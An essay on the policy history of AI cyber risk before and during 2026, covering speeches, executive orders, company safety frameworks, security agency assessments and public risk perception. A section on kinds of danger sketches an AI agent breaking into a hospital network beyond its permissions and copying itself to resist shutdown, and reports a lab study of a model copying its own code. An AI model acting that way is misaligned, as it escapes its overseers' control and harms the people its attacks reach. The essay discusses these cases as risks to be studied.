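# Why cyber risk did not become the entry point for catastrophic AI concern before 2026

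## What would it mean for cyber risk to be the entry point?

Cyber risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the danger that people will use AI systems to break into computers, or that AI systems will break in without being asked. Security agencies were better placed to understand this danger than any other from AI, because attacking and defending computer networks was already their daily work. Yet when governments began to discuss AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, around 2023, they talked mostly about AI helping someone make a biological weapon.

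Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gave a fair example of this in a speech on 26 October 2023 (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He listed chemical and biological weapons first among the dangers, then terrorism. Cyberattacks came next, in a sentence about criminals that also mentioned disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. Humanity losing control of AI came last, as an unlikely but extreme case. Warnings about biological risks had also reached the top of government in Washington. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, traced them from the heads of the leading AI companies to Vice President Kamala Harris (CNAS, 2024). In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, described biological weapons as being at "centre stage" in the summits and in wider discussion of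 catastrophe.

Officials had attached their worst fears to biological weapons, although the use of AI in cyberattacks was better documented. In the review's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical support. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in their attacks, though they could not say whether AI had made attacks worse overall. For biological weapons, they still found it hard to judge how far the difficulty of getting materials held people back. The officials' focus needs explaining, though it may not have been a mistake, since a rare disaster can reasonably worry people more than a frequent but less serious harm.

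Cyber risk was on nearly every list of serious AI dangers, but it rarely came first. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley mentioned cybersecurity alongside misuse and control. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes four US senators who named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons in a single phrase. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed cyber offence as one of three dangers for which the leading AI companies typically test their models.

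The claim that cyber risk "did not become the entry point" applies only to the years up to early 2026. That year, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, pushed AI hacking to the top of the US AI policy agenda, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. In June, the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, which Computer Weekly covered in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). By December, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was speaking of "potentially catastrophic risks" and cyber disruption in the same speech, according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*

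### Three tests

An entry point is the specific danger that first leads officials to take catastrophic AI risk seriously. Whether cyber risk played that role depends on what officials were thinking, so judging it requires observable evidence.

The most obvious sign that a danger is the entry point is that officials name it first when they explain why AI worries them. Order is weak evidence by itself, because speechwriters have their own reasons for it. Sunak, for example, put loss of control last while treating it as extreme. It probably matters more which other dangers officials group with cyberattacks. Grouping them with fraud treats them as a policing problem, while grouping them with pandemic weapons suggests a potential catastrophe.

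An entry point should also produce duties for AI models or the companies that develop them. The duty might be a law, a government test of new models, or a company's published promise to add safeguards when a model becomes too capable, though a promise is the least binding of these. Biological risk met this standard fairly well before 2026. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes government institutes in Britain and the United States developing biological tests for advanced models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

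In the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These may be good rules, and fear of AI may be one reason for wanting them. But laws like this would not make cyber risk an entry point on this test, however many were passed, because they place new duties on hospitals and water companies and none on the developer of the AI model that an attacker used.

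Finally, concern has to spread from the danger to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. An official who fears only that terrorists will get hold of AI has no particular reason to worry about the AI itself. This is the hardest test to apply, because a speech can raise both worries without one having led to the other. In that same announcement, from 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI and also discussed a cyberattack on a government department. But he based his argument about control on the prospect that AI systems might soon improve themselves, and brought up the attack later as a reason to strengthen defences at home. To pass the test, officials would have to draw the connection themselves, or change their minds about control soon after a cyber event and give that event as a reason.

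### How a cyberattack works, and who deals with it

All large programs contain mistakes. A mistake that an intruder could use to break a program's security is called a vulnerability, and a working method of using it to attack a system is called an exploit. Turning a known vulnerability into a reliable exploit can take a lot of skill. The software's maker can issue a repair, called a patch, but it protects only the customers who install it.

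Bengio and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages. Attackers study possible targets, find a vulnerability in one, build the tools to exploit it, get in, and keep their access long enough to do what they came for. Often they want money, and some use ransomware, which is malicious software that locks or encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. An attack on a shop can cost it a week's trade. An attack on critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and payments, can also hurt people who have never used the affected computers. AI can help at several stages of an attack, and by early 2026 it was particularly good at finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code.

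In the United States the National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian departments and infrastructure companies to defend theirs. GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart, and its National Cyber Security Centre advises government, businesses and the public. For a sense of the protective side of the job: in December 2026 the NSA urged an immediate change of encryption methods after AI companies had privately warned it about what was coming, as Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. (The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had actually broken modern encryption.)

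The UK AI Security Institute is a newer body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) for many kinds of danger. It has no networks of its own to guard.

### One attack, three kinds of danger

Misuse is harm that people deliberately do with an AI system. For example, AI-written ransomware is sold on underground markets, and a gang that buys it and uses it to attack a business is misusing AI.

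An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses methods its developers did not intend. In a harmless example given by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent, a system that acts on its own towards a goal, to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody had noticed because both goals had led to the same behaviour until then.

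In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system might copy itself to computers its owners do not know about and keep working after they try to shut it down. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2026 were not yet capable of escaping control in this way. By September, the Associated Press reported in SecurityWeek's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) that experts found it increasingly plausible for AI to break away and follow its own agenda.

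A cyberattack can belong to any of the three. Suppose a hospital loses its patient records overnight and has to turn ambulances away. In the first case, a gang could have used an AI model to find a vulnerability in the hospital's software, and now wants a ransom. In the second, a software firm could have told an AI agent to finish a job by morning. The agent needed a file it had no permission to read, so it broke into the hospital's network to get it and crashed the records system in the process. The firm never intended the break-in and switches the agent off. In the third and worse case, the firm cannot switch the agent off, because it has used the same hacking skills to copy itself onto other machines, and whenever technicians remove one copy, another gets back in.

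The doctors see the same blank screens in each case, but the remedies differ. Police and tighter access to the model might deal with the gang. For the agent that broke in to finish its job, developers would need to change how they train and supervise AI. Once the copies are loose, it is unclear who could do anything.

Biological weapons cover a narrower range of risks. Chin classes the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as intentional and caused by humans, which makes it misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that hacking ability, by contrast, is one of the things that could help an AI system resist people trying to regain control of it. Cyber should therefore have had an advantage on the third test, because an official who started with hacking could move more easily to concern about loss of control. Writers on catastrophic risk did not always make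 this connection clear. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) began its discussion of malicious use with bioterrorism, put cyberwarfare under military competition, and treated "rogue AIs" as a separate category.

### The candidate explanations

Six explanations for cyber's secondary place before 2026 deserve a hearing.

- People had grown used to cyber harm. Data breaches and ransomware were ordinary news, and earlier warnings of a digital catastrophe had not come true.
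- The consequences looked limited. A pathogen kills people directly, whereas a cyberattack mostly stops things from working, and it takes some argument to get from there to harm on the scale of, say, millions of deaths.
- Defenders need the same AI. A model that finds vulnerabilities can help a software maker to fix them first, so holding the model back might leave everyone less safe.
- AI was not good enough at hacking until 2026.
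- Organised interests favoured one warning over the other. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that press stories about AI and biology often featured the heads of companies and think tanks, and that this coverage grew into government activity.
- Cyber policy was already crowded. Governments had agencies, laws and budgets for computer security, so a new hacking threat had somewhere to go without anyone having to think about AI as such. The attitude outlived the period: the experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, argued that well-worn security controls could largely manage the threat from AI agents.

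All six explanations sound reasonable, which is part of the difficulty in explaining why something did not happen. Officials seldom record why they were not alarmed, so there is little evidence to rule explanations out.

The best check available on any explanation is a comparison with biology, because the same governments were judging both dangers in the same years. A good explanation has to be true of cyber and false, or much less true, of biology. The claim that AI was not yet good enough at hacking does not pass this test on its own, because AI's usefulness to a bioweapon maker was also unproven in 2023, and even in 2025 companies were saying only that they could not rule it out. Some other factor, perhaps the size of the feared harm, is needed to explain why officials were less calm about pathogens than about hacking. The argument about defenders faces a similar question, since AI can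 help to protect people against disease too.

Timing offers another way to test what held cyber risk back. If an obstacle was responsible, attention should have risen after it weakened, and 2026 is the year to examine. AI's hacking ability changed a great deal around then, while the public's familiarity with ransomware presumably did not. This supports the explanation that limited AI capability was the obstacle, but it doesn't rule out familiarity, which could have made people harder to alarm without preventing a big enough shock from alarming them.

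What people wrote at the time is better evidence than a recollection from late 2026, when everyone knew how things had turned out. For example, a 2024 company policy that treats hacking more leniently than biology, and gives the needs of defenders as the reason, is good evidence for the explanation about defenders. Conduct can also be evidence against a supposed motive. If the firms with the most to lose from rules on AI hacking were also asking for such rules, self-interest is a weaker explanation than it seemed.

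Several of the six explanations could be true together, and each might have been enough on its own, in which case removing any one of them would have changed nothing. Officials also have limited attention, and one vivid danger may have been all they needed to start worrying about AI, so cyber risk may not have fallen short in any way. If biological risk had better advocates in 2023, their work explains much of the outcome, and any weakness in the case for worrying about hacking explains less.

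## How did governments and AI companies rank cyber risk before 2026?

Between 2018 and early 2026, governments and AI companies mentioned cyberattacks in almost every important document they wrote about dangerous AI. They usually ranked cyberattacks alongside biological weapons, and occasionally above them. But biological risk was more often the reason for holding back a model or adding a safeguard.

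Cyber risk ranked highest early on. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues from universities, think tanks and companies looked about five years ahead. They sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security, and discussed digital security first. Much of their concern there was that AI would reduce the labour attacks require. To trick a particular employee into giving up a password, an attacker has to find out who that person knows and what they might believe, then write a message to match. Attackers therefore had to choose between a few careful attacks and many crude ones, and the group expected AI to remove much of that trade-off. They also expected AI to automate the search for vulnerabilities.

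The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence (Brundage et al., 2018) put hacking well ahead of biology, and the physical dangers it discussed mostly involved drones and other machines. But it described crime and espionage on a larger scale, which fell short of mass death, and its recommendations were non-binding. It urged policymakers to work more closely with researchers, and AI researchers to adopt practices from computer security such as red-teaming, in which friendly attackers try to break a system before hostile ones do.

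### Washington and Bletchley in 2023

By the summer of 2023, biological risk had caught up with cyber risk, at least on paper. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments, with no penalty for breaking them, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release and to pay attention to both biological and cyber risks, among others. But almost from the start, the record included the idea that hacking ability is partly a good thing. The companies agreed to test for cyber abilities while bearing in mind that these could have useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include in a product. They attached no such reservation to biological, chemical and radiological risks.

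Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive, and for the medium term, two or three years away, he concentrated on biology, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. He told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that people can't find with a search engine or in a textbook, and that models could already supply a few of the missing pieces, though unreliably. He thought that, on a straightforward extrapolation, models would supply all of them within a few years. His recommendations included computer security as a way to protect AI companies' own models from thieves and foreign states. He also asked for a system for testing and auditing new models. A senator who acted on this testimony would have regulated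 AI developers mainly because of the risk of biological weapons.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, is the best counterexample to any claim that cyber never produced a duty. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of how a model might do that:

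- by making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or use CBRN weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- by evading human control through deception.

Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and the results of red-teaming. Those results expressly included tests of whether a model could find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, so AI developers did have duties concerning cyber risk.

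Biden's executive order still gave biology more attention than cyber risk. Until officials could write a better definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models tend to be far smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. The lower one shows that somebody had worried about this, though not that officials thought biology a thousand times more dangerous. There was no lower threshold for models trained mainly on computer code.

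The rest of the order was similarly uneven. Biden devoted one part to AI and CBRN weapons, with a study of biosecurity risks and a scheme to get sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In the part on cybersecurity, he mostly told agencies to protect critical infrastructure and to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software, though he also told the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers who rent American computers to train large models that could be useful for hacking. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

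Two days after Biden signed his order, twenty-eight countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. It said they were "especially concerned" about risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, in that order, and then warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm. The order is weak evidence that they feared hacking most, because six days before the summit opened, its host, Rishi Sunak, had put chemical and biological weapons first and grouped cyberattacks with fraud. The declaration was not binding, and its signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep meeting.

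### What the security agencies reported

The security agencies knew the most about hacking, but they described a milder risk than the catastrophe raised at Bletchley. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. The centre's early work mostly concerned attacks by hackers on AI systems, rather than attacks that used AI. Its first published guidance, in April 2024, explained how organisations could run AI models built by others while protecting them from theft and tampering. The guidance, which the NSA issued jointly with CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries, did not present AI as a danger to the world.

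In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected the increase to come from improvements in existing techniques. It thought less skilled criminals would gain most, because AI would help them research targets and write convincing messages, and that this would add to ransomware attacks. The centre thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and would be limited to attackers with good data, expertise and money, mostly states.

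Its next assessment, published in May 2025 and covering the period to 2027, was more pessimistic. The time between the announcement of a vulnerability and the first attacks on it had already shrunk to days, and the centre expected AI to shorten it further. It expected some organisations to keep up and many to fall behind. If defences failed to improve, it saw a "realistic possibility" (in British intelligence reports, a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. It still thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then.

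The agencies mostly described a known harm that was getting worse. The 2025 assessment went somewhat further, because weaker critical systems across a whole country are a different kind of problem from better phishing emails. But it was written for the people who run networks, and its advice to them was familiar: install patches faster and keep up with the technology. Giving that advice is the centre's job, and it had no mandate to tell an AI company when to withhold a model. An official who relied on these papers would have found many reasons to spend money on defence but few to think about AI developers.

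### Anthropic's policy

Among the companies, Anthropic left the clearest record of how it ranked biological and cyber risks, because it wrote down some of its reasons and kept revising them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Version 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023, listed both CBRN and cyber threats as examples of catastrophic misuse (Anthropic, 2023). But Anthropic called biological weapons its "first area of effort" in testing, and expected to work with cyber specialists in the near future. It also modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

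Anthropic still treated cyber as a serious risk in that first version. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2 and promised that, before releasing any model that needed ASL-3, it would have leading experts try to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. These tests had to cover extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might later lower a model's level if defences improved, and it gave biological and cyber defences as equal examples.

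That balance was gone by the time Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. The policy set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once reached. The lower CBRN threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Cyber operations were the only item on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards.

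Anthropic justified the CBRN threshold partly by the state of defence. A model with this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". For cyber, however, it suggested that by the time models had advanced hacking skills, there might be evidence that a higher standard was unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar skills. Anthropic thus treated the mere possibility that defence would keep up as a reason to wait on cyber, even though the lack of evidence that it would keep up was a reason to set the CBRN threshold.

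The wording is probably older than May 2025. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists no edit to the cyber entry in either of the spring 2025 updates, which suggests the wording dates from version 2.0, in October 2024. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes a plan from that same month for its future ASL-3 safeguards, which it was designing to prevent severe misuse, "particularly" of CBRN technologies.

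Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed to consult experts on cyber risk, run specialised tests and consider giving the most capable models to some customers before others. But it could test for cyber abilities either before or after release, whereas it had to show that a new model fell short of the CBRN threshold before releasing it under ordinary safeguards.

This difference soon had consequences. On 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. It had concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, and its own rules required no firmer finding. Anthropic aimed the new safeguards on use narrowly at CBRN weapons. They included classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Other measures made the model harder to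 steal, which would presumably also hinder a thief who wanted it for hacking.

If Anthropic had been equally unsure about Opus 4's hacking ability, no such protections would have followed automatically, because there was no cyber threshold. The company would have had to document its findings and could have chosen to add safeguards.

On February 13, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which reported that every member company had a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Its table of thresholds included the entry on cyber operations from Anthropic's policy, although that entry set no threshold and only described what Anthropic was watching for. Eleven days later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which had no entry on cyber operations.

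Anthropic did not explain the removal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested that the company might have come to think cyber operations were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Radiological and nuclear risks disappeared at the same time, and the definition of catastrophe had become considerably more demanding since 2023. Both changes fit their guess but do not confirm it. Williams and Freund also noted that cyber had never been a formal category in the old policy.

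Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, the month in which Anthropic began to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos. Its table of thresholds has four rows:

- help with making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons;
- help with making new ones;
- opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage;
- the automation of research in key domains, including AI itself.

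The table has no row for cyber. Anthropic revised the policy again in April, May and July 2026, rewriting the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and adjusting the one for automated research. It did not mention cyber in any of the change notes, and version 3.4, effective from 8 July, still has the same four subjects.

Over two and a half years, as AI models became better at hacking, Anthropic moved cyber risk from required testing to a watch list, then removed it from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company still addressed the risk elsewhere. California had begun to require large developers to publish their own frameworks, and the separate document Anthropic issued to comply in December 2025 covers cyber offence. By the autumn of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models blocked most cyber work, and security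 professionals had to apply for fuller access. Anthropic built these restrictions although no cyber threshold in its main policy required them. The Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore good evidence of which dangers Anthropic was willing to make binding commitments about in advance, but weaker evidence of what it would do once a danger arrived.

### The other companies

AI companies had published twelve safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and nearly all of them covered both cyber and biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve. It was published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of safety frameworks. The three most common dangers in the comparison are biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research. By a count of its summary table, every framework except Naver's covers cyber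 in some form, if Cohere's concern with malware qualifies. Every framework except Cohere's covers biological weapons.

METR found that only Anthropic discussed cyber offence as something to investigate further before including it. Most of the others described it separately, often as specifically as they described biology. The table below gives examples of the abilities or test results that six companies used to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release without more safeguards. It shows one level for each company that had several.

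| Company | Biological or CBRN weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helps a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
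| Meta | Spreads known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help |
| Microsoft | Gives a moderately skilled person meaningful help with a known threat | Gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Amazon | Enables a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably | Enables a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
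| xAI | Answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | No figure; relies on the model's basic policy of refusing |

OpenAI formally treated cyber and biological risk as equals. It promised not to release a model that reached its "High" level in either until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Google DeepMind used nearly the same wording for both. Meta's framework covered only cyber risk and chemical or biological weapons, and Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical level in either if it could not reduce the risk. Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, listed cyber offence first and biological weapons last, qualified by "potentially". If the rest of the industry had followed one of these documents instead of Anthropic's, it might have given cyber risk more weight.

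OpenAI had equal rules for biological and cyber risk, but its models triggered the biological safeguards first. In July 2025 it began to treat ChatGPT Agent as High for biology, as a precaution. It did not treat a model as High for cybersecurity until GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. For about seven months, then, OpenAI had the safeguards its framework required for biology but no equivalent for hacking. Google DeepMind, however, disclosed in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 that the Pro model had set off an early warning for cyber, meaning a successor might soon reach the threshold, and that it had sped up work on safeguards in response. At least one leading company was therefore acting on cyber risk a year before Mythos Preview, although this drew little attention outside the company.

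xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the widest gap between the two. For biology and chemistry it had a numerical test, developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. For cyber it cited outside assessments that put its models below a human professional, and relied on the models' basic policy of refusing harmful requests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add an awkward detail. A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the ones in the draft, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. The timing does not prove a motive, but it does show how little a threshold is worth before a company has committed itself to it.

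The companies that did set cyber thresholds kept a lot of discretion over how to apply them. The Frontier Model Forum found that most of the thresholds would be crossed if a model either helped people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carried out an entire attack by itself. Nearly every company also treated the discovery of zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker, as a major step. But the companies had no shared definition of "significant" help, and the Forum expected them to weigh the benefits to defenders before deciding that a model was too dangerous. The frameworks also generally left out highly skilled state hackers, who the Forum thought were perhaps the most capable of causing great harm. For biology, by contrast, several companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, had extra levels for models that helped experts.

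It is mostly impossible to tell from the frameworks why the companies ranked dangers as they did. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that most covered between two and four kinds of danger without explaining the choice. Anthropic's sentence about defenders is valuable partly because so few companies wrote anything comparable, but it gives only Anthropic's reason, and the other eleven companies may not have shared it.

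### Europe and California

In July 2025 the European Union gave cyber risk a stronger standing than it had anywhere else. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The list does not rank cyber below biology. As quoted by METR, the part on cyber covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier or more damaging, including attacks on critical infrastructure. For each of the four risks, a company has to define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way for companies to show that they have met their duties under the EU's AI Act, which are legally binding.

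California's legislators treated biological and cyber risks less evenly. Their law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon, whoever is directing it, but covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang used a model to plan and run an attack on a hospital and checked each step, the attack would probably fall outside that clause, however bad the damage. The legislators had treated biological weapons as a problem of misuse and cyberattacks as something much closer to loss of control, although the security agencies had not been describing cyberattacks that way.

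## Had people grown used to cyber harm and to warnings of worse?

By 2023, government officials had been hearing bad news about hacking for decades. Some of it was about real harm, such as emptied bank accounts and locked hospital files, and the rest was warnings that hackers would one day black out a country or bring down its banks. People who say the world had "grown used to" cyber risk tend to merge two explanations, that people were used to the harm and that they were used to the warnings, but either could be true without the other.

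Habituation is the tendency to react less to something the more often it happens, so a public habituated to cyber attacks would react little to another one. Loss of credibility means that people stop believing warnings after enough false alarms. A public that had only stopped believing warnings would ignore the next one but still be shocked by a real attack.

### The routine losses

In 2025 people reported $20.877 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), 26% more than the year before (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). They filed more than a million complaints, up from 288,000 in 2015 (ASIS International, *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*). Actual losses are higher because many victims never report them.

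Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. In IC3's table, investment scams came first at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment, came second at $3 billion. The "data breach" category came to only $435 million. Most of the losses therefore came from tricking people, which can be done without breaking any software.

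The 2025 figures were also the first in the centre's 25 years to include a section on AI scams. The section covered 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). An official who encountered AI through these statistics would have seen it as a new way to commit familiar kinds of fraud.

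Britain's nearest equivalent is the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which covers organisations. In the 2025 survey, 43% of businesses said they had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, mostly phishing. The average cost of a business's most disruptive breach was about £1,600, which is an annoyance for most firms. But a minister who judged the problem by the typical breach would have missed the increase in serious incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre, which deals with the worst cases, counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before.

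### What frightens people

The best-known study of weariness with computer security is *Security Fatigue* (Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues, 2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It analysed interviews with 40 ordinary computer users. The interviewers had not asked about fatigue, but more than half of the users brought it up in some form. They were tired of passwords and warnings, and some doubted that anything they did would make a difference. Forty interviews at one point in time can show that this weariness exists, but not that repeated attacks caused it. The weariness was also mostly about chores such as changing passwords, and people who are tired of those may still fear an attack on the power grid.

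In 2026, many security leaders at large companies had so many decisions to make about AI threats that they froze, according to Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026). But their budgets for dealing with those threats had grown, so this doesn't seem like indifference.

Research on risk perception probably explains more. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, to rate 30 activities and technologies on characteristics such as how new they were and how likely they were to kill. The characteristics fell into two groups. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) described a similar pattern across 81 hazards. One group, which he called dread, combined lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The other covered how new and poorly understood a hazard was. People's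 desire for strict regulation followed dread much more closely than it followed unfamiliarity.

Those early studies did not include hacking, so applying them to it takes some guesswork. A biological weapon would presumably score high on dread, and ordinary cybercrime would not. If so, cyber risk drew less concern before 2026 more because the harm was mostly lost money and data than because it happened often. A new danger that caused the same kind of loss might also have drawn little attention.

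Later work on cyber risk mostly fits this reading. Paul van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, surveyed 436 British and American students about 16 online hazards. Dread and catastrophic potential helped predict how risky a hazard seemed, but the students rated personal dangers such as identity theft and cyberbullying among the riskiest.

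In experiments for *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and colleagues (2022) showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when the reports included deaths. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack, even when the effects were the same. Dread explains this second result less easily. People may take an attack less seriously simply because it is a cyberattack, though the experiment could not show whether habit was the cause.

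Opinion polls offer some evidence against the idea that people had grown used to cyber harm. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked people in 19 countries which of several dangers were major threats to their own country. A median of 67% chose cyberattacks from other countries, compared with 61% for the spread of infectious diseases, even though it was the third year of a pandemic. But calling something a major threat in a poll takes little effort, and it doesn't show that people would demand a law.

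### The Binance theft

In the same 1987 article, Slovic observed that a train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a nuclear reactor, can cause an uproar if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is a rough test of where AI hacking stood between these two cases by late 2026.

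On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, equal to some 30% of all the losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025. A specialist quoted in ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) compared the theft to a bank robbery at internet speed. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. The FBI, the Secret Service and the tax authorities asked the industry to block transactions from the thieves' addresses (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). By then companies had frozen roughly $3 billion.

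Politicians could have linked the theft to AI, but at least one prominent politician did not mention AI in her statement. In House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to $6.3 Billion Binance Hack* (2026), Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, used the theft to argue for consumer protection, tougher standards on financial crime and cybersecurity, and accountability in the crypto industry.

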